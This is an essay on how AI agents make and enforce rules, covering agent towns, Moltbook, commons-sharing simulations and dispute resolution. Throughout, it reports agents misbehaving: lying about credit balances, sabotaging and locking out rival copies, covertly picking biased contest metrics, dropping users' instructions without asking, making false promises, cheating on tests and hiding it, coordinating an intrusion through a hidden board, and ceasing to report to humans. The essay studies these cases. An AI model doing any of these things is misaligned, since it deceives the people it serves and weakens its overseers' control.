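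Members of the Claude town obeyed its rules against violence, theft and arson, but not always its rule against deception. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none when it still had some. No other town had as many. The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, since one lie told to five neighbors counts as five cases. Still, the town had passed a law on testable claims, and this did not stop members from lying about their balances.

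### Whose idea was the law?

Much of this lawmaking followed suggestions in the prompts. Flora proposed the tax on inactive agents in the Claude town. Emergence AI had given Flora a role that included pushing for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and working towards an economy in which doing nothing was expensive. Kade's role included proposing controversial laws. The original constitution already required evidence or a repeatable demonstration before any discovery was recognised, so the law on testable claims extended an idea that people had supplied.

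The agents still drafted and voted on the laws. All five towns had the same roles and the same constitution, yet the Claude town added 32 articles and the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none. The prompts seem to have supplied many of the ideas, but whether a town acted on them depended on its model. To find out how much the agents contributed, researchers could remove the political suggestions from the roles and see which laws still appeared.

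Emergence AI also supplied an AI administrator, separate from the town's residents, to put the laws into effect. It reviewed each proposal for clarity and, after a successful vote, amended the constitution, registered a new tool or removed an agent. A group of agents on the open internet would have to build or hire an equivalent.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents sometimes make rules when nobody has asked them to. Anthropic had three copies of a Claude model work on the same piece of software for four hours. It told each copy to rewrite the software in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. No outcome could satisfy all three instructions. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each of several models.

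With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent forcibly shut the others out or did not end. In some runs, all but one agent gave up. Most runs with the newer Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In these truces, the agents often apologised, undid what they had done to one another and asked a person to settle the conflict between their instructions.

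Agents running on more capable models were not always gentler. Those running on the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and only later restored their access and negotiated. Such truces may have come about partly because one side had already won.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the model behind the crime-free Claude town. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that the town's agents could all succeed at once. Their 98% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would make rules when its principals wanted incompatible things.

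In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents went beyond a truce and held a contest, agreeing that the project would go to the language with the best performance. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and handed over the project.

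The Rust agent was in much the same position as buyer A, who wants a rule close to its own interests but has to choose one B will accept. B may reasonably accept a lopsided rule if the alternative is worse, and a biased contest may well be better than hours of sabotage. But the losing agents could not see the reasoning behind the choice of measures, so they may not have known how lopsided the contest was. They might have done better to let someone with no stake in the result choose the test.

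The losers kept their word although nobody could have forced them to, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes agents can govern themselves. But an agent can bind itself to a rule more easily than it can commit the person it works for. By keeping their word, the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking permission, which an employee would normally need before giving away a client's main demand in a negotiation.

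### Norms on an agent-only social network

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, which became popular in early 2026. A person sets up an agent and installs Moltbook's instructions, which soon had each agent return every 30 minutes to work through a checklist on the company's server.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in 189 Moltbook communities with at least 100 posts each. In 130 of them (68.8%), they found at least one recurring type of post that a language model judged to be a clear norm. This probably overstates how much the agents had agreed on, because the count included nearly identical posts that created units of a digital token. These posts made up 57% of everything on the site. A format that many agents repeat is a norm in the usual sense only if they think others ought to follow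 it.

Some agents expressed views about what others ought to do. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token messages in communities that had nothing to do with tokens, and 305 of them were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the messages had not reached. All the complaints were verbal, and they were few compared with the roughly 356,000 token messages that agents posted on 9 February alone.

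In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, an earlier and smaller study, Manik and Wang (2026) found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings than other posts did. They identified instructions and warnings by keywords, such as "use" or "run" for an instruction and "risky" for a warning. The result suggests that agents express caution in the right places, but the study could not show whether any agent had carried out an instruction or heeded a warning.

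Moltbook's agents could easily penalise bad posts and comments by voting them down, but they almost never did. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers punish because they expect better deliveries later, but an agent on Moltbook earns nothing by taking part, and few stay long enough to benefit from a better site. Two days before the 40-day study ended, 96.5% of the agents had already stopped posting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which examined whether long exposure to Moltbook changed how individual agents behaved, also reported that their social dynamics differed starkly from those of humans.

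The platform's own rules had much clearer effects. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. Its instructions at first only encouraged agents to upvote good posts, and agents ignored this advice until upvoting became a step in the checklist. Anyone who saw only the later votes might have mistaken them for a custom the agents had developed.

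On 14 February Moltbook also acted on the kind of spam the agents had complained about, adding an instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main forum. By Hadfield and Weingast's definition this was closer to law than the complaints were, because an identifiable body had deliberately chosen the rule. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to about 4,200, but activity across the site was also falling, and cryptocurrency's share of the forum dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The share fell to 15% by late February, then rose to 53% after Moltbook introduced a puzzle for agents to solve before posting and relaxed its limits on following other agents.

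## Fair shares of common resources among programs

Each token message on Moltbook took almost no effort to send and left less room for everyone else's posts. A forum like this is a commons, a resource that many can use and that shrinks with use. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, describe networks of programs that pool processor time, memory and battery power because none has enough alone. A newer example, from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is a group of agents that all spend from one prepaid credit balance at an online service.

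The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a commons will ruin it, even though all of them lose by doing so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had not ruined theirs. Farmers in Spain had shared irrigation water, and villagers in Japan had shared forests, under rules they made themselves. Ostrom explained in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that in laboratory versions of the problem, strangers who could not communicate took too much, but letting them talk reduced the damage.

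From about 2012, the computer scientist Jeremy Pitt and colleagues at Imperial College London tried to give programs institutions of this kind. In this work, which they call computational justice, they study how programs with no central controller can share a pool of resources so that it lasts, and whether the shares are fair.

### Ostrom's principles as code

Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting commons tend to follow. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of them into rules that a computer can apply.

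| Ostrom's principle | Rule in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only members may request a share, and a gatekeeper can exclude them |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | The head of the institution grants requests in order of arrival or gives everyone an equal ration |
| 3. Users help make the rules | Members vote each round between the queue and the ration |
| 4. Monitoring | A monitor, also a member, checks 1% or 10% of members each round |
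| 5. Rising penalties | Offenders lose their share for 5 rounds, then 10, then 15, and then their membership |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | The head cancels a penalty on appeal if nobody has reported the member in the previous 30 rounds |

The other two principles are that outside authorities leave the institution alone and that large commons contain smaller ones. The simulation had no outside authority and only one institution at a time.

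The code separates what a program can physically do from what the rules empower it to do. Any program can send a request, but the request counts only if the sender is a member, has not already asked in that round and is not serving a penalty. Any program can also take more than its share, but if the monitor reports this, the member's count of offences rises by one and the head gains the power to impose the matching penalty. The software can therefore compute from a log of events which powers each program had at any moment.

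### How long the institutions lasted

Pitt and colleagues ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 rounds. The pool held at most 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 rounds, so lean periods followed rich ones. At the start, 100 of the 120 programs were members.

At first all the members were honest, and only half of the outsiders stole. With boundary checks alone, every pool was empty by about round 140. Adding rules for sharing let a fifth of the institutions last more than twice as long. When members could also vote on which rule to use, all 100 institutions lasted to the end.

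A flaw in the comparison weakens this apparently strong support for letting members take part. Without voting, an outside controller chose the sharing rule by the same process but only once every 50 rounds, while members voted every round. The advantage may have come from reacting faster, so a controller that checked the pool every round might have done just as well.

The researchers then made half of the members willing to take up to 20% more than their share, and had 5% of members take the wrong amount by accident. Under the first three principles, four-fifths of the pools were empty before round 140. Adding monitoring saved nearly all the pools, but the institutions expelled far more than 50 of their 100 members, many for accidents, because a single offence meant exclusion. Adding rising penalties kept every pool from running dry, and many more members stayed. Adding appeals kept still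 more members, although a few pools ran dry early because some deliberate cheats won their appeals. Over a whole run, members obtained about 760,000 units under three principles and 1.58 million under all six, out of a possible 2 million.

Monitoring can also destroy a commons, because it draws on the same pool of resources. Each check used 50 units, so checking 10% of 100 members used 500 units a round. When every member was honest, this emptied all the pools before round 150, whereas checking 1% of members emptied very few. When half of the members cheated, checking 10% saved 70% of the pools and checking 1% saved none. An institution therefore needs to know roughly how honest its members are before it can decide how closely to watch them.

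### Combining claims to a share

A common resource pool can last even if its members don't get fair shares. Ostrom's second principle, as worded in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, relates what users receive to what they contribute. Members of the simulated institutions contributed nothing and could choose only between allocation by queue and allocation by ration.

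*The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) draws a richer idea of fairness from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In 1966 Rescher listed seven grounds on which people have thought someone deserves a share: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and ability or merit. He thought that each was inadequate alone, and that dividing resources fairly means identifying which claims are legitimate in the circumstances and finding a way to combine them.

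In Pitt's version, each claim produces a ranking of the members. With *n* members, first place earns *n* points, second place *n* − 1, and so on. Each claim has a weight, and a member's score is the weighted sum of its points. The highest scorer receives everything it asked for, then the next highest does, until the pool runs out.

Suppose programs A, B and C share 100 hours of processor time each round. A and C each request 50 hours, and B requests 40. So far A has received 100 hours, B 120 and C 105. The points below follow a teaching example in Pitt and Mertzani's *Distributive Justice* (2024), with each claim weighted equally.

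| Claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (has received least) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution (has put most in) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Service (has spent longest running the pool) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 |

C gets 50 hours and B gets 40. The remaining 10 hours are too few for A, which gets nothing.

The members then vote on the weights. Each ranks the claims by how well it did under them and splits the points evenly between tied claims. A gives equality 3 points and the other two claims 1.5 each. B gives equality 1, contribution 3 and service 2. C gives service 3 and the others 1.5 each. In total, equality gets 5.5 points, contribution 6 and service 6.5. Claims that score above the average of 6 gain weight and those below it lose weight, so equality now counts for less.

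A received nothing in this round, and its best claim is now weaker. If the other rankings stay the same, A will get nothing in the next round either, and the vote will again go against equality. Like the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model, A has a complaint that the others can safely ignore, so letting members set the weights does not by itself protect a minority.

Pitt's experiments gave a member in A's position more protection, because three of the eight rankings measured equality: how much a program had received, how often it had received anything, and how satisfied it was. Tripling the weight of equality in the example has a similar effect. If the members make this change after the first round, A and C score 11 each in the second round and B scores 8, so B waits. In the third round, A and B score 11 each and C waits, so by then each program has waited once.

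### Measuring fairness over time

Pitt and colleagues measured fairness with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equal and rises with inequality. For each program, they used the fraction of its total demand that it had received over the whole run. In the example, any single round scores 0.33 because two programs get everything they requested and one gets nothing. The three rounds together score 0 because each program has received two-thirds of what it requested.

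An equal ration of 33 hours would score about 0.05 in every round and overall, since it always meets a larger share of B's demand, which is smaller. The queue is less fair than the ration in any one round but fairer over all three. It also lets programs finish their jobs, which matters if a 50-hour job is useless when stopped at 33 hours.

The simulations showed the same pattern. When members adjusted the weights, single rounds were often somewhat unfair, but the overall result was very fair, more so than with equal rations or fixed weights. Adjustable weights were also the only version in which the institution lasted and programs that kept the rules came out ahead. However, the fairness measure is based on what each program demands rather than what it needs, so a program that asks for twice what it needs appears badly treated.

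### What language models do with a commons

The programs in those earlier simulations followed simple formulas. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues had language models manage a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, agents fish a lake for up to 12 months and talk between catches. The fish left after each catch double, up to a limit of 100 units, but if fewer than five units remain, the lake collapses. Five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely, but if they take 12 each, the lake is empty in the third month. Two other scenarios use a pasture and a polluted river.

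The resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

Some newer models can do this arithmetic well enough to exploit it. In a three-agent fishery described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then caught five fish. It had worked out that the lake could spare nine and that the others were taking none. The lake survived, so this would count as a success on a measure of sustainability, even though one agent had used a false promise to get the whole catch. In another case, the same model announced that it would catch two fish but took none to avoid pushing the total over the limit, so not every broken promise was greedy.

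Other agents still take too much. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared an electricity reserve. Each was told to keep its own supply running, but none was told to protect the reserve. The paper calls their overuse self-defeating because it left less electricity for all of them later.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the most informative successor to GovSim, tests agents that can write binding laws. Each of five agents needed seven fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the game and showed the voters its effects. If a law won a majority, it applied in every later round. Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with 40 runs in each condition.

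When the lake could feed everyone, groups without laws got through all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs. This is much better than the 2024 result, although the games differ. Groups with laws managed it in 75% of runs, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank to a capacity of 56, laws hardly helped. The success rate was 2.5% with them and zero without.

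A lake of that size yields 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five, so exiling one member would have balanced supply and demand. Under Rehm's measure, a run with exiles still counts as a success as long as nobody starves. The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across the standard runs, whether fish were plentiful or scarce, laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed.

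Agents were much more willing to exile a member if the exile would happen later. Rehm took a law from one run and replayed the vote with small changes. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named a member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come only in a future crisis. A gap remained when voters saw the full code, and most of them described the removal in their own words, so they had apparently noticed it. One could defend this preference as fair, since a rule is harder to aim at an enemy when it is adopted before anyone knows whom it will affect. Other votes were plainly self-interested. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview showed that a peer would be removed, and 3% of the time when it would be removed itself.

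Groups that succeeded with a reserve rarely had to exile anyone. When the group began with 100 units in a treasury, 11 of the 40 runs succeeded, and all five members stayed in ten of them. Letting the models reason at length also produced 11 successes, but every one involved removing members. Pitt's programs could take turns because getting less in one round did them no lasting harm. Rehm's agents could not miss a meal unless they had savings, so fairness over time depended on a reserve. Most groups failed even with the 100 units, although a shortage of seven fish a round adds up to only 84 over the whole game.

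### Whose need is it?

An agent that goes hungry in Rehm's game cannot continue, but a real program that runs out of processor time can usually stop and resume later. Suppose one program needs 50 hours to schedule a hospital's operations and another needs 50 hours to render a film trailer. Waiting harms neither program, but a delay in scheduling may harm the hospital's patients. The need belongs to the program's principal, and others can learn little about it from how the program behaves in the pool.

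Pitt and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their rules forbid a program to demand more than it needs or to hold back what it could contribute, but no monitor can enforce either rule without inspecting the program's internal state. Pitt and Mertzani substitute average past demand for need, and rank the programs with the smallest average first. This discourages exaggeration, but it also ranks the hospital behind any program that usually asks for little. A better test would use evidence from outside the program, such as proof that it represents a hospital.

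Equality is also hard to apply. If a company runs ten instances and a household runs one, equal shares for programs give the company ten times as much, and it could get more by starting more instances. Equal shares for principals would remove that incentive but would require thin identity to show which programs belong to whom. Even then, it isn't obvious that a hospital and a household should get the same amount.

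Contribution is easier to check, because a log can record who put what into the pool, and rewarding it gives principals a reason to contribute. But doing so favors those who have more to give. Pitt and Diaconescu suggest that households with solar panels or small wind turbines could pool their electricity and let software divide it. If the software ranked households by contribution alone, one with a large sunny roof would always come before one with a small shaded roof, however cold the second house was. Rescher's view that no single ground is enough seems right here.

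Ostrom's third principle gives a say to the people a rule affects, here the households. Their programs could vote for them, but Rehm found that adding one sentence to the prompt could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A vote that changes so easily may not reflect what the household wants. It would be safer for the households to agree on the weights themselves and leave the programs to apply them. The weights would also need to bind every household, because one that told its program to hold back would lose out to those that did not.

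The households might not choose the fairest rule. Pitt and Diaconescu point out that constant adjustment can be distressing, and that some people may prefer a stable arrangement even if it is somewhat unfair to them. A family might reasonably accept a little less electricity over the year in return for knowing each morning how much it will have.

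## Bringing, proving and deciding a case

Trading agents that have agreed on a rule can still disagree about whether one of them broke it. In the case of the missing translation, the shop owner's agent has paid $40 but found no Spanish catalogue by 3.20 a.m., so it complains to the marketplace where it met the seller. The seller's agent replies that it delivered the file at 3.12.

### Making the complaint

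A complaint depends on the buyer's agent noticing that something is wrong. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents often passed off incomplete work as complete. An agent that did the same here might tell the shop owner that the catalogue was ready.

The agent also has to know where to complain. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, lets a seller specify this in advance. In *Level 4*, part of an earlier draft of the protocol, the seller publishes a small file that names a dispute service, the governing law and an address for complaints. The buyer's agent can read the file before paying and avoid sellers that offer no way to complain.

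The marketplace's software must be able to process the complaint too. The IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) proposed a machine-readable procedure because existing dispute frameworks were not designed for the number and speed of conflicts between agents. It was only a draft and was due to lapse in April 2026. If the seller's agent has already shut down, the marketplace will need thin identity to find an owner who can answer the complaint.

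### Whether agents report one another

A victim has an obvious reason to complain. If the victim doesn't notice the wrong, the only one able to report it may be a witness, such as a second agent at the translation company that saw the first one skip half the work.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested how agents treat a cheating teammate. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers wrote. Each of the three had a coding task with a faulty test, taken from those Ozer and Nti had used. In 140 teams, the fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own task and that "everyone does it". Nobody had asked the other agents to report cheating. Two Claude models told the user about the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while five other models did so in 0% to 20%.

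GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, so it never opened the message and had nothing to report. Most of the other agents read the message. Telling agents that an auditor reviewed the chat made no clear difference to the reporting rate, which was 31% when they were told and 29% when they were not.

The two models that reported the cheat were also the only two that never cheated, and an agent that has joined in the cheating has less reason to report it. Agents running on DeepSeek cheated in 78% of cases when the fourth agent was silent and in 98% after it confessed, and some justified this as the team's established practice.

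Something similar may have happened when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and that one reasoned it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. One possible reason is that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and outside investigations were continuing when Anderson wrote in August.

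Training can also weaken reporting. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracked agents as they trained on group rewards. In a takeover scenario, reports to humans fell to near zero by step 100 of training and stayed there until step 200. In a cyberattack scenario, they were near zero from step 150. The agents still mostly recognised what was wrong. In a third scenario, reporting dipped and then recovered, so the loss isn't inevitable. The paper suggests that the training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group. Researchers have also begun to ask whether models will shield other models from correction or shutdown, which would be a more serious obstacle than failing to report.

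A marketplace could pay agents to report rivals' suspicious conduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes such a bounty, paid once a person or an automated overseer has verified the report. Reports could make collusion riskier even if some were wrong. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that agents should be able to blow the whistle, but that the system needs protection against false reports.

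A bounty can make false reports profitable. If the bounty is $20 and one false report in ten gets through, a false report earns $2 on average. If the reporter must also put down a $2.50 deposit and loses it when the report fails, a false report loses 25 cents on average (0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $2.50). The deposit could also deter an honest agent that has no money, so the marketplace might waive it for victims.

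### What each side can prove

Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, ask which record counts when two agents' records disagree. For example, a seller's log might show that a file was sent at 3.12, while the buyer's log shows no file arriving. The agents' signatures don't settle the question, because a false entry can have a valid signature.

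The terms the two agents agreed to are the easiest thing to prove. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how the protocol records them. Before paying, the buyer's agent fetches the seller's terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It compares this code with the fingerprint the seller quoted. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the system records the fingerprint with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms.

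Suppose the terms promised "the full catalogue". If the seller later produces a version that promises only "product names", its fingerprint will not match the one on the payment, so neither the buyer nor a judge has to trust the seller's files. But nobody can reconstruct the terms from the fingerprint, so the proof is lost if neither side can find its copy. An agent that exists for one night should therefore leave its copy with its owner.

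The standard only records the agreement. It doesn't make the agreement enforceable or show whether anyone delivered anything. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that it doesn't solve models' mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) says the standard halts riskier choices until a person approves them, but the association says it never slows or blocks a deal. If the association is right, any pause would have to come from the buyer's agent or the payment system.

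Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, helps show what an agent was authorized to buy. The Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* page describes a signed mandate for purchases made while the user is away, with limits such as a spending cap, permitted kinds of merchant and an expiry time. A mandate for up to $50 of translation before 6 a.m. would stop the shop owner from claiming that the agent had no permission to buy.

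Delivery is harder to prove. A buyer that wants its money back can refuse to sign a receipt, and a seller can sign a record of a file it never sent. The marketplace can avoid both problems by passing the file along itself and giving each side the same log of signed steps. Neither side can then change its story without the other noticing. Fisher and McCormack would put the record of an agreement on a blockchain, so that neither party controls it. A $40 sale does not need a blockchain as long as the marketplace has no stake in the outcome.

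In this case the shared record shows that a file did arrive at 3.12. The buyer's agent had looked in the wrong folder. When it opens the file, it finds the product names in Spanish and all the descriptions still in English.

### From the act to the intention

The marketplace can order a refund without knowing why the descriptions were missing, but it needs to know why before expelling the seller for fraud. The seller's agent may have misread the order, run out of computing time, or planned to take full payment for half the work. The delivery log would look much the same in all three cases.

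Contract law usually assumes that someone considered the terms and decided to accept them. Fisher and McCormack point out that a person who uses an agent may instead have set general limits in advance, and that it is hard to show afterwards how the agent applied them.

The agent's written reasoning can serve as evidence, as it might in the camera sale. In the experiment on cheating teammates, one Kimi agent wrote that the team norm was to hardcode, or write the expected answer directly into the program. This is good evidence that the agent had noticed its teammate's conduct and taken it as a precedent. But the seller's owner usually holds such notes and could withhold them. Even complete notes may be misleading, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations were only partly faithful.

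A pattern across sales may be better evidence than anything the agent wrote. Suppose the seller left out the descriptions in 38 of 40 orders from customers who paid in advance, and in none of 40 orders from customers who paid on delivery. A misreading would not depend on when the customer paid. The marketplace can make this comparison only if it keeps records of many sales, and it should check whether the two groups ordered different kinds of work.

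Investigators can also rerun the seller's agent with the same order and change one detail, such as the time of payment. No court can do this with a human defendant. The test is weaker if the owner has updated the model since the sale, or if the agent can tell it is being tested.

### Who should decide a $40 dispute

The remaining disagreement is about whether "the full catalogue" includes the descriptions. The seller's agent argues that its listing was for short texts and that the price was far too low for long ones.

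| Who decides | State in late 2026 | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human arbitrator | Long established | Courts will usually enforce the result | An hour's work costs more than $40 |
| An AI, with a human arbitrator's approval | Available for some construction cases | Faster than a person alone | The person may approve errors |
| AI jurors alongside human arbitrators | Planned by Circle, not live in October | Cheap enough for small disputes | Jurors may share the same errors |
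| Human jurors who stake tokens | In use at Kleros since 2018 | Jurors have money at risk | Jurors earn by agreeing with one another |

Human arbitrators have a large advantage in that their decisions can be legally enforced. According to the Legal Context Protocol, awards under the American Arbitration Association's rules are enforceable in over 170 countries under an international treaty, the New York Convention. A marketplace's own software can take a seller's deposit but not money from the seller's bank account.

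In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who both choose to use it and who argue only in writing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on past construction awards and examples labelled by experts. The AI first sets out its understanding of each side's submissions, and the parties correct it. A human arbitrator then reviews the AI's proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. At launch the service did not cover agents' disputes, though an argument over a translation would suit a procedure based on documents.

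The law firm Travers Smith warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output and that a human reviewer may miss its mistakes. A Canadian case shows that failing to check the output can have serious consequences.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) because it concluded that the human arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority to an AI. A care provider had claimed roughly C$1.2 million from a public health body, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider missed a deadline. The court found that every article and precedent he had relied on for his legal reasoning was fictitious, and it told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first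 publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The judge did not object to every use of AI, and thought an award might survive a minor lapse. The main objection was that the parties had chosen a particular person to decide. The judge also said arbitrators should write their own reasons because people often discover that their first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. The objection about choice has less force if both traders agreed to an AI judge beforehand. The point about writing reasons still applies, because an AI can produce a fluent justification for either result.

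EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports a plan made specifically for agents. Circle issues a stablecoin and is developing a blockchain called Arc. In October 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a system in which AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators to assess disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. He did not present it as a working service.

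Kleros, an online court that runs on a blockchain, relies on a different incentive. People deposit its tokens for a chance to serve as jurors, and the software draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and a share of the tokens that the minority loses. Jurors who cannot consult one another are meant to vote for the truth because each expects the others to do so. This seems reasonable in an obvious case, but in a difficult one, a juror who notices something the others will probably miss earns more by ignoring it.

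*Level 4* describes settling disputes afterwards as uneconomic when deals are frequent and cheap, and suggests that a go-between could compare what was promised with what was delivered before releasing the payment. A program that checked the language of each paragraph would have found the untranslated English descriptions within seconds, but it could not have decided whether the seller had promised to translate them.

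### How many votes a panel is worth

How much more reliable five jurors are than one depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, exactly four are right in 41.0% of cases, and exactly three in 20.5%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time. If the five always make the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single juror.

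Jurors that run on one model are much closer to the second case. They learned from the same data and tend to misread the same passage in the same way. If the model wrongly interprets "catalogue" as a list of names, five copies will probably all make that mistake. Randomness in their answers may split the vote when the model is nearly undecided, but the majority will then mostly match the model's usual answer.

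Using different companies' models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

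*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). Five were worth just under two, and adding more similar judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. People's errors were also correlated, but the comparable figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions.

On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8% on that set and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. But a marketplace may not know in advance which model will be best for its disputes, and the panel beat the average judge, which scored about 67.5% on the first set.

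Calling in people only when AI jurors disagree would miss cases where the jurors agree on the wrong answer. In Kohli's first test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 29 of those. Referring every split vote to a person would have required 681 human decisions per thousand cases and still missed those unanimous errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so ordinary disputes might produce fewer splits. A marketplace should still have people review some unanimous verdicts as well as the divided ones.

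### Whether AI judges favour AI

Suppose the shop owner writes the complaint personally, in a hurry and with two spelling mistakes, while the seller's agent has already filed four tidy paragraphs with headings. An AI judge might prefer the agent's statement because of its presentation rather than anything to do with the catalogue.

There is evidence of two such preferences. Ozer and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that model judges tend to favour text written by their own model. In "AI–AI Bias" (2025), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models chose the machine-described options more often than people did. Neither study tested verdicts in a dispute. The bias could be smaller there, because the judge has evidence to consider besides the writing, but it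 would matter most in close cases.

AI judges have also done well at some tasks. The 2023 research found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 85% of cases that were not ties, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Ozer and colleagues used two models to read the agents' reports. The models agreed 95% of the time on whether a report had mentioned the teammate's cheating. They agreed almost as often on whether an agent had excused its cheating as normal, but such excuses were rare, so their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. A model may be better at finding what a document contains than at interpreting it.

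The researchers hid which model had written each text and chose judges from two companies. They counted a finding only if both judges or a human reviewer supported it. A marketplace could copy these steps, but the style of a text could still reveal its author. Letting each party correct the AI's summary of its case before the judgment, as the American Arbitration Association does, would help. The shop owner could then check that the AI hadn't missed the main point because of the spelling mistakes.

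The marketplace could measure the bias. It would pick a few hundred old disputes and have a person and a model each write a statement for both sides, using the same facts. An AI judge would then decide each dispute several times, with different combinations of human-written and machine-written statements. If the buyer won 60% of the time with a machine-written statement and 52% with a human one, the judge would have an eight-point bias towards AI writing. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, notes that one attraction of AI systems is that people can rerun them with slight variations to look for bias.

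### Precedent

Suppose the judge decides that a full catalogue includes the descriptions and awards the shop owner $25. The next morning another customer brings the same complaint about the same listing. It would be unfair for that customer to lose, and sellers could not plan around rulings that changed daily. The register of precedents in *Governance by Design* would help with both problems.

Arbitration does not guarantee such consistency. In the Quebec case, another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, and the Quebec Superior Court held that this was no reason to annul the award. Courts in China have used software to promote consistency. Chesterman describes systems that show a judge similar cases before the ruling and warn if the proposed outcome differs significantly from past ones.

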